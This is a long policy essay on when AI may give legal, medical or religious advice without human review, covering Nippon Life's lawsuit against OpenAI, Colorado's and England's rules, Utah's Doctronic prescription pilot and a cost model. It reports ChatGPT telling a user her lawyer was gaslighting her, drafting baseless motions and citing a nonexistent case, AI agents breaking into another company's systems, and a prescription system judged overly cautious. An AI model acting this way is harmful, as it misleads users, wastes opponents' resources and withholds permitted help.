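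The tenant with the summons could get all three from a chatbot in under a minute. Working out that her answer is due on Monday means applying the law to her facts, but it takes little judgement because the chatbot only has to count days. Telling her to argue that the landlord broke his duty to repair the heating takes much more legal judgement, because the defence may fail or may require her to pay the rent into court.

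Rules that confine software to general information can also make it less useful. A tool that asks the tenant whether her paper has a case number is already dealing with her facts. Bednarz and colleagues report that use of a traffic-ticket tool at the Los Angeles Superior Court more than tripled after the court redesigned it to look up each user's ticket. A family-law chatbot without access to the facts of a case reached only 60% accuracy, too low to deploy. The first result doesn't show whether drivers made better choices, but together the two results suggest that a legal tool becomes more useful as it comes closer to giving advice.

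### A settled disability claim

Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance through her employer. The insurer, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, approved her claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow in August 2019 and stopped paying in November 2021. She hired lawyers, sued, and settled in January 2024. Nippon paid her, she gave up all further claims about the policy, and the court dismissed the case with prejudice, so she could not bring it again.

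The rest of this account comes mainly from the complaint Nippon Life (2026) filed against OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026, so much of it is one side's allegation. In January 2025 Dela Torre told her lawyer she believed the settlement rested on errors and missing documents. He disagreed and reminded her that she had signed a release and that the case could not be reopened. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and it answered that he was. She fired her lawyers and kept using ChatGPT.

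ChatGPT drafted a motion to reopen the case under Rule 60(b) of the federal rules, which lets a court undo a final judgment on limited grounds. The motion argued that her former lawyers had pressed her to sign a blank signature page and that she saw some of the terms only later. The judge denied the motion in February 2025, held that the settlement was valid, and wrote that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

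She filed 21 other motions in the closed case, as well as a subpoena and eight notices and statements. She also sued two other companies and, in March 2025, added Nippon to that lawsuit. By the time Nippon sued OpenAI, she had filed 44 motions and similar requests in that lawsuit and 14 requests for judicial notice, which ask a court to accept a fact without proof. One document appears in both counts. After Nippon's lawyer was hurt in an accident and the judge gave him extra time, she asked the court to make him prove his injuries.

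One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway* as a 2013 decision about arbitration by a federal court in South Carolina. No such decision exists at that citation. When Nippon asked ChatGPT about the case, the chatbot gave a summary and the same false citation. The model may have garbled a real case rather than invented one, because the Supreme Court of Illinois decided a *Carr v. Gateway* about an arbitration clause in 2011.

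Nippon attributes all the filings to ChatGPT, partly because of their phrasing and a scales-of-justice icon that also appears in the chatbot's answers. The phrasing and icon are weak evidence that ChatGPT wrote any single document, but Dela Torre has told a court that ChatGPT is a tool designed for people in her position.

The answer about gaslighting did more damage than the invented case. Dela Torre already had a broadly correct answer from her lawyer. If the complaint is accurate, ChatGPT's comments on the lawyer's tone persuaded her to distrust it. Neither retrieval nor a citation check would have caught this, because ChatGPT's answer cited no law.

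### What Nippon claims and how OpenAI replies

Nippon makes three claims. The first is that OpenAI wrongly induced Dela Torre to break the settlement, which is called tortious interference with a contract. Under Illinois law, Nippon must show that OpenAI knew of the contract and intentionally caused the breach. The second is that OpenAI aided her abuse of process, which is the use of court procedure for an improper purpose such as revenge. The third is that OpenAI practised law without a licence. Nippon wants about $300,000 for its legal costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order forbidding OpenAI to practise law in Illinois.

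OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case in May 2026, arguing that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill (RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*). It also argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use a tool to do it, and that the judge in her own cases should decide whether her arguments were any good. In July, OpenAI added that Nippon should take its complaints to Dela Torre. It also relied on the litigation privilege, which shields what people say and file in court from later lawsuits (Mealey's *OpenAI Says Law, Privilege Bar Insurer's Pro Se Legal Advice Suit* (2026)).

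In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, Kalish (2026) accuses OpenAI of contradicting itself by telling the court that ChatGPT advances access to justice while comparing it with a research aid. The two positions are less contradictory than they sound, because a law dictionary also helps people without understanding anything. OpenAI's comparison is weakest when ChatGPT reads a lawyer's letter, takes a side and drafts a motion, which a dictionary can't do.

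Nippon replied that if ChatGPT is a tool, its maker is responsible for it, as any manufacturer is for a product. It said the intent lay in how OpenAI trained the model, and alleged that the company knew about Dela Torre's conversations because it monitors chats. It also noted that OpenAI itself had described AI agents that broke into another company's systems as "hyperfocused" on a goal. OpenAI answered that persistence is not enough, and that the question is whether the AI desired the outcome.

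Kalish thinks the case would be easy if a friend without a licence had given Dela Torre the same help, since Illinois exempts only people who act for themselves. He notes that Nippon sued under the state's older licensing statute, which was written for unlicensed individuals, rather than a 1917 law that bans corporations from providing legal services. The 1917 law looks like a better fit for a company that runs a chatbot. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that licensing is the wrong way to look at the case and that the real failure was in the product's design.

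The interference claim seems hard to prove. Dela Torre told ChatGPT about the settlement, but a company whose software processes a fact does not know it in the way an adviser would. The licensing claim is simpler because it depends only on whether drafting a motion from a user's own facts is practising law and whether OpenAI is doing the drafting, not on anyone's intentions. But Nippon is an odd plaintiff for this claim, because licensing laws exist mainly to protect people from bad advice and Nippon is the opponent of the person who got the advice.

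In an earlier case, a small Illinois law firm sued DoNotPay, a company that advertised a "robot lawyer", on behalf of law firms across the country. A federal judge dismissed the suit in November 2023 because the firm had not adequately alleged that it lost clients or reputation, according to ABA Journal's *Judge tosses UPL suit against 'robot lawyer' DoNotPay*. Nippon can at least cite its legal bills as harm. The US Federal Trade Commission later acted against DoNotPay for deceptive advertising, which did not require it to decide whether the software practised law.

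On 9 October 2026, Kalish described *Nippon Life* as pending. A ruling for Nippon on the motion to dismiss would only let the case continue, and a ruling for OpenAI could rest on the litigation privilege or on intent, without deciding the licensing question.

Nippon says OpenAI changed its terms on 29 October 2025 to forbid people from using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports that the policy makes an exception where a licensed professional is involved. The ban may help OpenAI in court, but it does little for the tenant, who probably hasn't read it, if the chatbot answers her anyway.

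### AI-written court filings

Dela Torre is an extreme example of a common practice. Kalish cites two recent studies that found writing flagged as AI-generated in more than 18% of filings by people representing themselves, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. The figure is an estimate, because detection software misses some AI writing and flags some human writing. Bednarz and colleagues add that courts report a marked increase in the number and length of these filings.

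Neither trend shows how many of the new filings are worthless. A tenant who uses a chatbot to file a valid answer on the fourth day adds to the 18% just as Dela Torre's motions do, and without the chatbot she might have filed nothing and lost by default. But Dela Torre could produce a motion in minutes, while Nippon paid lawyers to read and answer each one. Anyone deciding what AI may do for people without lawyers has to consider their opponents too, some of whom also have no lawyer.

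### Colorado decides whom not to pursue

In September 2025, Colorado's Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel, which disciplines the state's lawyers and pursues people who practice law without a license, adopted a policy of generally not prosecuting providers of legal tools that meet a list of conditions. The policy does not change the law. IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver, calls it the first of its kind. The table applies the main conditions to a tool that helps tenants answer eviction cases.

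| Condition | What it means for an eviction tool |
|---|---|
| The matter cannot lead to jail, affect a child's safety or end someone's parental rights | The policy expressly allows eviction cases |
| A lawyer supervises the work, or serves as compliance officer and enforces quality standards | A lawyer need not read each tenant's answer |
| The provider states that it is not a lawyer or law firm and discloses its privacy policy | The tenant must acknowledge both before relying on the tool |
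| The provider warns users who could lose legal rights | The tool should warn the tenant that missing the deadline could lose her the case |
| The provider takes reasonable steps against errors and invented cases, and warns users about them | The provider needs some way of testing what the tool produces |
| The provider does not knowingly let users abuse the legal system | The provider may have to act if it learns that someone is filing dozens of baseless motions |

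The provider must also refund fees for work it doesn't do, and may not promise results or claim to be as good as a lawyer. The condition about lawyers leaves wide discretion. A compliance officer could meet it with a sampled audit, regularly reading some of the tool's answers, but one who approves a quality manual and never reads an answer might also qualify, and the tenant would then get close to unsupervised advice.

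The policy gives providers limited protection. It is a pilot that will last at most three years, and the office can change it at any time. It doesn't give providers a defence if a user sues, and it doesn't apply in other states. It wouldn't have stopped Nippon's lawsuit, because a private company brought it. ChatGPT would probably not qualify, since people also ask it about criminal charges and child custody.

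Bednarz and colleagues wrote their toolkit, published in September 2026, to help other states adapt the idea. It comes from IAALS and the Duke Center on Law & Tech and draws on discussions with more than 250 people. It also offers states conditions to consider beyond Colorado's. States could require a tool to tell users when a problem is beyond it and direct them to a more capable tool or a legal professional. They could also require providers to carry insurance, and could give them a chance to fix an honest mistake before facing prosecution.

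The people consulted disagreed in particular about which areas of law to exclude and whether to require a lawyer's involvement. A minority of Colorado's committee opposed excluding any area because the need for legal help was too great, while one regulator elsewhere wanted to exclude immigration as well because swindlers already exploit immigrants. Requiring a lawyer raises costs, and some participants argued that it would recreate the problem the policy was meant to solve. They suggested that experts in software design or translation might improve a tool more than a lawyer would. North Carolina's cheaper approach to document software requires a lawyer licensed in the state to review it, but not to stay involved afterwards.

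### England licenses the firm

By contrast, English law reserves only certain activities to authorised people, including conducting litigation and speaking in most courts, so anyone may give ordinary legal advice, and so may a chatbot. Answering the tenant's question about her summons would not raise the issue that *Nippon Life* raises in Illinois. A company would still need authorisation to run a case for a client.

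Garfield.Law received that authorisation in 2025, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority announced the company as the first law firm to provide legal services through AI. It helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court, which handles most money claims up to £10,000. The software drafts reminders, formal demands and court documents, and guides the client through the process up to trial.

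The regulator accepted several limits before it approved the firm. The system may not propose case law, which language models are especially likely to invent. It takes a step only after the client approves it. The firm must check the quality of its work, protect confidential information and carry insurance, and named solicitors are responsible for whatever the system produces. Philip Young, the solicitor who co-founded Garfield, said at the launch that he was checking every output and expected to move to a sampled audit later.

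A client's approval gives limited protection, because a business owner can confirm that an invoice is unpaid but not that a claim form pleads the right cause of action. The ban on case law protects more, since it removes one kind of error entirely. It works for simple debts, where the outcome usually depends on a contract and an invoice, but would severely limit a tool for disputes that depend on precedent.

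The regulator has since authorised another AI-based firm, LawFairy, again on the principle that named solicitors are answerable. Neither licence covers a general chatbot. Garfield's clients are mostly creditors, so the person without a lawyer may be the debtor who receives the claim.

| Service | What a lawyer does | Main recourse if it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, used directly | Nothing | Unsettled in the United States |
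| Tool covered by Colorado's policy | Supervises the work or enforces quality standards | The user can sue, and the regulator can prosecute if the tool breaks the conditions |
| Garfield.Law | Answers for the system's output | The firm's insurance, and discipline of the firm or its solicitors |

### New York's guidelines and bills on licensed advice

The New York State Bar Association's guidelines of October 2026 focus on lawyers' own duties. They cover supervising AI, using AI agents (which carry out tasks as well as answer questions), and systems that the public uses directly. Lawyers in New York are already responsible, within limits, for the work of assistants they supervise, so a legal aid group that puts a chatbot on its website has a professional reason to check it. As a voluntary body, the association can guide its members, but it has no power over a technology company that offers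 legal answers with no lawyer involved.

New York legislators have considered a much stricter approach. When Nippon sued OpenAI, they were advancing a bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. It is unclear whether the bill became law.

A law can forbid AI to pose as a professional without forbidding it to give advice. Since January 2026, California has barred AI products in health care from using titles or wording that imply a licensed professional is providing the care. Illinois went further in August 2025 and forbade the use of AI to provide therapy, though licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. Applied to law, a rule like California's would have stopped a chatbot from telling Dela Torre that it was an attorney, but Nippon does not allege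 that this happened. A rule like Illinois's would have forbidden the drafting as well, but it would also stop a chatbot from telling the tenant which form to file.

### Whom licensing protects

The traditional case for licensing is that people cannot judge legal advice until it has failed them. The Supreme Court of Illinois took this view in 1841, describing the state's licensing statute as protection against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". A licence also gives the client an identifiable person who owes them a duty of loyalty and could lose their career. Software strengthens the argument in one respect. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* warns that AI can produce documents that look legally sophisticated but contain serious errors, so readers can no longer rely on clumsy drafting to alert them.

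Critics reply that the rules also protect lawyers' income. Bednarz and colleagues call the protection of the public the "integrity function" and the protection of lawyers from competition the "insulation" effect. They cite research by Nora Freeman Engstrom and James Stone of Stanford on American motoring clubs, which once handled tens of thousands of legal claims a year for their members. During the Depression, bar associations used the licensing rules to drive the clubs out of this work, without documented evidence that they had harmed anyone. Even now, many disputes over the rules start with a report from a lawyer, often when no consumer has complained.

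The history is good evidence about motives, but it doesn't settle whether a particular rule protects people today. A motoring club employed lawyers to handle a narrow range of claims, while a chatbot answers questions about anything, and the lack of documented harm may be partly because nobody was recording it. The reformers also have allies who stand to gain. Bednarz and colleagues acknowledge that looser rules benefit technology companies and investors, and that evidence about the effects on consumers is still limited. They also doubt that looser rules alone would produce enough good tools for people on low incomes, who may not be profitable customers.

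The argument for protection is strongest when a person would otherwise have hired a lawyer or, like Dela Torre, already had one. It is weaker for the many people who cannot afford a lawyer, because blocking a legal tool doesn't get them one. Many would ask a general chatbot instead.

The uncertain law also most burdens the tools that regulators have most reason to prefer. A small company that builds an eviction tool with a lawyer's help has to deal with dozens of different state rules, while ChatGPT answers the same questions in every state. Bednarz and colleagues report that such small companies limit what their tools do for fear of prosecution. One participant in the toolkit's workshops argued that if regulators will not prosecute OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, they should not pursue smaller providers either.

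## When may medical AI act without a clinician?

Medical AI may act without a clinician only under narrow, temporary permissions. In the best documented case, Utah has agreed to let an AI system from the company Doctronic eventually renew common prescriptions, including many for high blood pressure, before a doctor looks at the case. But seven months into the programme, doctors were still approving every renewal. Illinois forbids AI from providing therapy, and US law can treat software that gives patients medical advice as a medical device.

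### What Utah agreed to

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can suspend a state rule for one company for a limited time to learn whether its product is safe without the rule. The agency that enforces the rule must agree. In October 2025 the office signed such an agreement with Doctronic and the state's licensing division, and patients were using Doctronic's service by early 2026.

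The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's AI system to renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. The system may not start a drug or change a dose. The list of permitted drugs had 192 entries, including vitamins, antidepressants, birth control pills and blood thinners. It left out controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers.

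A patient first proves her identity and photographs the label or the bottle. The software checks that the name matches, then searches for more recent records on Surescripts, a network that carries electronic prescription records. If it finds a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a doctor. Otherwise it asks the patient what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests the drug requires.

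The system must also escalate cases that are complex, fall outside clinical guidelines or contain conflicting information. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

### From full review to sampling

The agreement reduces the doctors' role in three stages. The first is sign-off, and the last is a sampled audit with escalation.

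| Stage | What a doctor reviews | If the system wrongly approves a renewal |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 patients | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it | The doctor can stop it |
| Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards | The patient may already be taking the drug |
| Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases | Probably no doctor reads it |

Reviewing every case at the start protects the first patients and produces the evidence for reviewing fewer later. By the last stage, doctors routinely review only the exceptions and a sample of the other cases.

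The first stage is less likely to reveal dangerous errors if they are rare. If one renewal in 100 were dangerous, doctors who reviewed 250 would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, their chance would be 22%, and they would still have to recognise the danger.

During 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy made the first stage stricter. Under the original terms, 250 patients renewing the same few drugs could have moved the whole list to the second stage. Now each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office must still approve the move. It also took two drugs off the list: butalbital, a sedative found in some headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

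The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but it needs good information to know when it should. Doctronic must send monthly reports and pass on complaints and any harm it becomes aware of. It may not hear about every harm, because a patient who has a stroke may be treated at a hospital that never tells the company. The signed plan lists measures for each stage, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no passing scores. Most of the measures track agreement, speed or customer satisfaction, and patients' health is covered mainly in an annual review.

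### The first results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They wanted more information on the other 9%, which a second doctor also reviewed. At least one doctor accepted 97% of the recommended renewals. Because the second doctor saw only the cases the first had queried, the second review could only raise the acceptance rate.

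On these numbers, about two requests in every 100 were renewals that neither doctor accepted on the information available. The drugs would not necessarily have harmed those patients. In an update about three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rated the risk in the disagreements reported by then as ranging from none to "minor-to-moderate".

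The system declined to renew in the remaining 28% of cases, whereas the leading general models almost never declined a question about Islamic law. Doctors agreed with 69% of its clinical escalations and considered the rest overly cautious. One of Doctronic's founders said the company could tune the system to approve more. That would spare some patients a needless delay, but it could also let through cases that the old settings caught. The reviewers should therefore check the new version as closely as the first.

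A high rate of agreement also doesn't rule out errors caused by missing information. The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case on what the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention her kidney disease, the doctor wouldn't know about it either, and both would agree to renew the prescription. Users in the Oxford trial often left out facts in this way. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another, which is encouraging but has the same limitation. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

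The three-month update mentions no serious safety incidents. But doctors had approved every renewal, so this is little evidence of how the system would perform alone. Outside testers who tried to trick the software found possible weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

The evidence before launch was even weaker. Utah officials said they had considered company data in which the AI's treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases (Medical Economics, 2026). Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. Deciding how to treat a new complaint is also a different task from deciding whether a long-standing prescription is still right.

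### The medical board's objection

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter on 20 April asking the state to suspend the programme immediately. They had learned of the programme only after it was running. They argued that each refill requires a new clinical judgement about the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who refill without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

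The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That addressed the concern about patients at the time, but not about the later stages, which were the point of the programme. In a June letter, the American College of Physicians (2026) also urged the board to preserve doctors' oversight.

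Doctronic bases its case on current practice, saying in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, or after a standard set of questions. The board described what a renewal should involve, so both accounts may be true. If they are, an AI system that asks every patient about side effects could be more thorough than a busy clinic. But the clinic usually has the patient's record, while Doctronic's system began with a photograph, a prescription history and the patient's own answers.

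The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the programme should require access to the patient's existing health record. The slides for the board list better use of records among the improvements to the programme. The board now has a working group that gives feedback on new proposals.

Every renewal carries a doctor's name, even if no doctor has read it. Under the agreement, the licensing division will not discipline doctors merely for being named as the prescriber on renewals they left to the AI, as long as they had no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue. The office requires companies to carry insurance against their AI's errors or set aside their own money for claims, and Doctronic has a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its system. The doctor's name therefore gives the patient someone to hold to account, but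 it is weaker evidence of care than a name on an ordinary prescription, because the doctor risks less by not reviewing the renewal.

### Wider permissions and outright bans

In October 2026 Utah approved three more programmes. One goes beyond renewals by letting an AI system from Nolla Health diagnose mild acne and start treatment with approved creams and gels. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that this programme also has three stages of review by doctors. Another programme covers exercises for pelvic floor problems.

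The office says it is less willing to test AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. Testing it on acne fits this rule because patients can easily stop using a cream that irritates their skin. By the same rule, the blood thinners on Doctronic's list deserve more caution than its vitamins, and they can get it because each group of drugs advances separately.

Illinois took the opposite approach to mental health. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of August 2025 was one of the first laws to explicitly prohibit the use of AI in therapeutic decisions, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The Act has no first stage that could lead to more autonomy for a chatbot. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots lets companies offer them if the companies tell users they are talking to AI and limit what they do with personal information.

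Staged review is harder to apply to therapy than to a refill, because harm may build up over weeks of conversation in which each message looks acceptable, and a reviewer has no dose or blood test to check. This is a good reason for caution, but a complete ban prevents the supervised trials that could show whether it is still needed. The Illinois Act exempts religious counselling, so it would not stop a chatbot from telling the angry husband whether he is still married.

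Federal law treats medical software differently depending on who uses it. Under a 2016 statute, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it makes recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the reasons for them, and if it does not analyse medical images or signals. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify for this exemption, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate it as a device, although the agency often chooses not to regulate low-risk products.

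Doctronic's system arguably crosses this line as the programme advances. While a doctor approves each renewal, it resembles a tool for professionals, even though patients also talk to it. Once it sends renewals straight to the pharmacy, no professional reviews its reasons first. Utah can waive only its own rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. The programme therefore depends partly on the FDA's position, which a later administration could change.

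### The blood-pressure prescription

Suppose a patient runs out of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug on Doctronic's list. She photographs the bottle, Surescripts shows the same dose, and she reports no new symptoms. The system still has to find out whether the drug is working, but it cannot measure her blood pressure. A pharmacist can, as a comment in Drug Topics (2026) points out. Without a reading, she could stay on a dose that no longer controls her blood pressure, which is what the medical board fears.

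Lisinopril can also raise potassium to dangerous levels and injure a fetus. An AI system could reasonably renew it without a doctor once the earlier stages have gone well, provided that:

- the dose is unchanged and the patient has no worrying symptoms;
- a recent blood-pressure reading is within the agreed range;
- her record shows recent, normal tests of kidney function and potassium;
- she is not pregnant or trying to become pregnant.

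If a patient renewing lisinopril is missing only a blood pressure reading, a 30-day renewal and a measurement at the pharmacy would usually be safer than letting her run out. If she may be pregnant, a doctor should decide that day what she takes instead. If she asks whether to stop lisinopril because it makes her cough, she is asking about a change of treatment, which Utah's agreement leaves to clinicians.

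### What carries over to law and religion

Staged review would suit a legal tool. Garfield.Law, the English debt-recovery firm, also expected to move from checking every output to checking a sample. A tool for tenants could start with a lawyer reading each answer before the tenant sees it, as long as the lawyer replies within hours. Each type of case could then move to the next stage of review separately, as each group of drugs does in Utah.

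Court records would show within weeks whether tenants had filed on time or lost by default. The quality of the legal argument is much harder to measure. A judge may not rule on the landlord's duty to repair the heating for months, or at all if the case settles, and a tenant with a good defence can lose because a witness didn't turn up. The results would therefore justify reducing review of forms and deadlines before reducing review of advice about defences.

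Outsiders can't check a religious ruling against an outcome. If a chatbot wrongly tells the husband that he is still married, he has no symptoms and no court corrects him. A fatwa office could still measure how often its muftis would have given the same answer. Utah has mostly measured this kind of agreement so far, but it could later compare renewals with hospital admissions, which a fatwa office has no equivalent for. Comparing answers would miss any mistake that the muftis shared, such as the one that Ibn Abidin found in nearly twenty books. The reviewers would also have to follow the same school as the person asking, since a Hanafi mufti might mark a correct Jordanian answer as wrong.

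Agreement with muftis is good enough evidence that the chatbot can handle questions like the one about eye drops, so those answers could move from full review to a sampled audit. It is poor evidence for the divorce question, because a mufti who approves the chatbot's draft sees only what the husband typed, just as Doctronic's doctors saw only what the AI had gathered.

The power to stop an AI system is the part of medical oversight that is hardest to apply to religious advice. Utah can halt Doctronic's prescription renewals because the company needed the state's permission to begin. A fatwa office can withdraw its own chatbot but not a private one such as SheikhGPT, whose developer can skip every stage of review.

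## When is unsupervised advice better than no advice?

Unsupervised advice is better than no advice when people who rely on it make fewer harmful mistakes than they would by guessing. But requiring human review helps everyone who can get reviewed advice, so whether to allow unsupervised use depends heavily on how many people can get it. Poor Americans get enough legal help for fewer than one in ten of their civil legal problems. Believers can often reach a scholar by phone, but some are too embarrassed to ask.

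### Who goes without legal help

Low-income Americans get no legal help, or too little, for 92% of their civil legal problems, according to the Legal Services Corporation's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. The Corporation distributes federal money to legal aid groups, which turn away 49% of eligible applicants, or close to two million people. The 92% figure comes from *The Justice Gap Report* (2022), which the Corporation based on a survey of about 5,000 adults. Of those who had not sought help for a problem, 46% gave cost as a reason.

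Legal aid also has an income limit, which in 2026 is $41,250 for a family of four, according to the Legal Services Corporation's *LSC says $2 billion needed*. Bednarz and colleagues estimate that over 100 million more Americans earn too much for legal aid but can't afford a lawyer. That estimate is generous because it includes people with up to twice the median household income, some of whom could pay for help with a simple matter.

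Volunteer lawyers could not meet the need for legal help in the United States. According to Bednarz and colleagues' figures, American lawyers would each have to raise their unpaid work from about 30 hours a year to over 900 to give every household with a legal need even some help. *Lawyers’ Monopoly and the Promises of AI* (2025) also concludes that free lawyers won't solve the problem, and recommends looser licensing rules, simpler court procedures and responsible use of AI. World Justice Project's *The Global Justice Gap* estimates that 1.4 billion people worldwide have unmet civil or administrative justice needs.

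Many people don't recognise that their problem is a legal one, so money is not the only obstacle to getting help. The tenant who mistook her summons for a letter from her landlord might not have called a lawyer even if it had cost her nothing.

### Why some believers don't ask a scholar

Many Muslim communities have no full-time religious leader. ISPU's *US Mosque Study 2020* found that half of American mosques had a full-time paid imam, up from 43% in 2010. Omar Shahin of the North American Imams Federation told the Missouri radio station KBIA that only about 1,000 of 2,500 mosques had an imam at all. He said this was partly because small communities often can't pay a living salary. Communities that do have an imam may still lack someone qualified to rule on a disputed divorce.

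But a believer with a phone can usually reach a scholar elsewhere. Egypt's Dar al-Ifta launched an app called FatwaPro in June 2022, mainly for Muslims in Western countries, according to its *E-Fatwa in the AI Age*. The National's *Fatwa centre offers advice to thousands every day* describes a call centre in the United Arab Emirates where 40 muftis answer 1,000 to 1,500 calls a day. The centre promises to take callers off hold within three minutes. Alexandre Caeiro, who teaches Islamic studies in Qatar, suggests that women and Muslims living abroad may have gained most from online access to muftis. Distance is therefore a weaker argument for unsupervised advice in religion than cost is in law, except where the scholar insists on meeting in person, as Jordan does for the angry husband.

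A phone line doesn't help someone who can't bring herself to call. Jewish law forbids married couples physical intimacy for at least 12 days from the start of menstruation, and for generations women could take questions about this law only to male rabbis. Ynetnews' *Revolutionary hotline provides halachic counsel for women* reports that many women didn't ask, and either observed the law too strictly or gave up on it. The Forward's *With Female Religious Scholars, Orthodox Women Open Up About Sex* adds that needless strictness can cause months or years of suffering and worsen fertility problems.

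Religious institutions have addressed this with human advisers. Nishmat, a women's study centre in Jerusalem, and its American branch have trained close to 220 women to advise on these laws. The advisers follow rabbis' rulings and issue none of their own. They have answered more than 300,000 questions since 1997, according to Shayna Goldberg, one of the advisers. Another adviser writes in JOFA's *A Primary Address for Women* that the website's anonymity lets women ask about their most intimate situations, and that she phones a supervising rabbi when in doubt. Marie Claire's *Dial-a-Fatwa* describes a similar hotline, where female Muslim scholars take 200 calls a day.

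Chatbots meet the same need. In *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues gave 13 young women in Lahore a WhatsApp chatbot about menstrual health for two weeks. The women asked it about things they had hesitated to raise with family or friends, and often checked its answers with other people or on Google. Some of the LGBTQ+ respondents in *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) valued a chatbot's confidentiality, but others feared that their data would end up in the wrong hands.

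Embarrassment is a good reason to offer anonymous advice, but anonymous advice can still be supervised, because a reviewer can check an answer without knowing who asked. The person asking must still accept that someone will read the question.

### Comparing the two rules

Suppose one rule lets people receive advice only if a qualified human has reviewed it, and another lets everyone rely on unsupervised advice. Comparing the harm caused by each rule requires six quantities.

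| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Chance of a harmful error in an unsupervised answer |
| H | Harm done by such an error, in dollars |
| s | Share of errors that review catches |
| c | Cost of review to the person asking, in fees and delay |
| a | Share of people who can get reviewed advice |
| q | Chance of a harmful error by someone left to guess |

Unsupervised advice costs pH per person on average. Under the review rule, people who get reviewed advice still suffer from the errors that the reviewer misses, which cost them p(1 − s)H on average, and they also pay c. Everyone else guesses, at an average cost of qH. The average cost of requiring review is therefore:

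a[p(1 − s)H + c] + (1 − a)qH

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a wrong answer costs a tenant $10,000 and a chatbot makes a harmful error 8% of the time. Unsupervised advice then costs an average of $800 per tenant. Now suppose a rule requires human review, which catches 60% of errors and costs $300, but only 30% of tenants can get it. Those tenants lose an average of $620 each, $320 from missed errors and $300 for the fee. The rest have to guess, and 35% of them guess wrong, so they lose an average of $3,500 each. The average across all tenants is $2,636, and nearly all of it falls on those who have to guess.

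In a second invented case, an error does $100,000 of harm and 98% of people can get reviewed advice. Unsupervised advice costs $8,000 and requiring review costs $4,130, so requiring review is better. This case changes both the harm and the access to reviewed advice, so the table shows the effect of each change separately.

| Harm from an error | People who can get review | Unsupervised advice | Requiring review |
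|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 30% | $800 | $2,636 |
| $10,000 | 98% | $800 | $678 |
| $100,000 | 30% | $8,000 | $25,550 |
| $100,000 | 98% | $8,000 | $4,130 |

Requiring review is the cheaper rule only if enough people can get it. With these error rates, the threshold is about 94% of people if the harm is $10,000, or about 86% if it is $100,000. Higher stakes worsen a chatbot's error, but they also worsen a bad guess made without advice, so they don't justify requiring review that most people can't get.

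If people with access to reviewed advice use it and everyone else uses the chatbot, the average cost is lower than under either rule, falling to $746 in the first case and $3,590 in the second. This is an argument against banning unsupervised advice, but it assumes that people who could get reviewed advice will still do so.

### Where the comparison can go wrong

Easy access to AI advice may draw people away from experts they could have reached. Bednarz and colleagues expect AI to reinforce a growing do-it-yourself attitude to legal problems, and Graciela Dela Torre already had a lawyer when she turned to ChatGPT. In the second invented case, the mixed arrangement becomes worse than requiring review if more than about 12% of the people with access to an expert use the chatbot instead. In the first case, it remains far better than requiring review even if all of them do.

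AI can also direct people to experts. A chatbot that recognises a summons can refer the tenant who received it to a legal aid office she would never have thought to call. No study seems to have measured which effect is larger.

How many people have access to a lawyer also depends partly on political decisions. The Legal Services Corporation has asked Congress for $2.1 billion, which it says would let legal aid groups serve all the eligible applicants they now turn away. If officials come to regard a chatbot as good enough for poor people, they may be less willing to pay for lawyers. In *Access to A.I. Justice*, Simshaw warns of a two-tier system in which the poor are stuck with inferior AI help.

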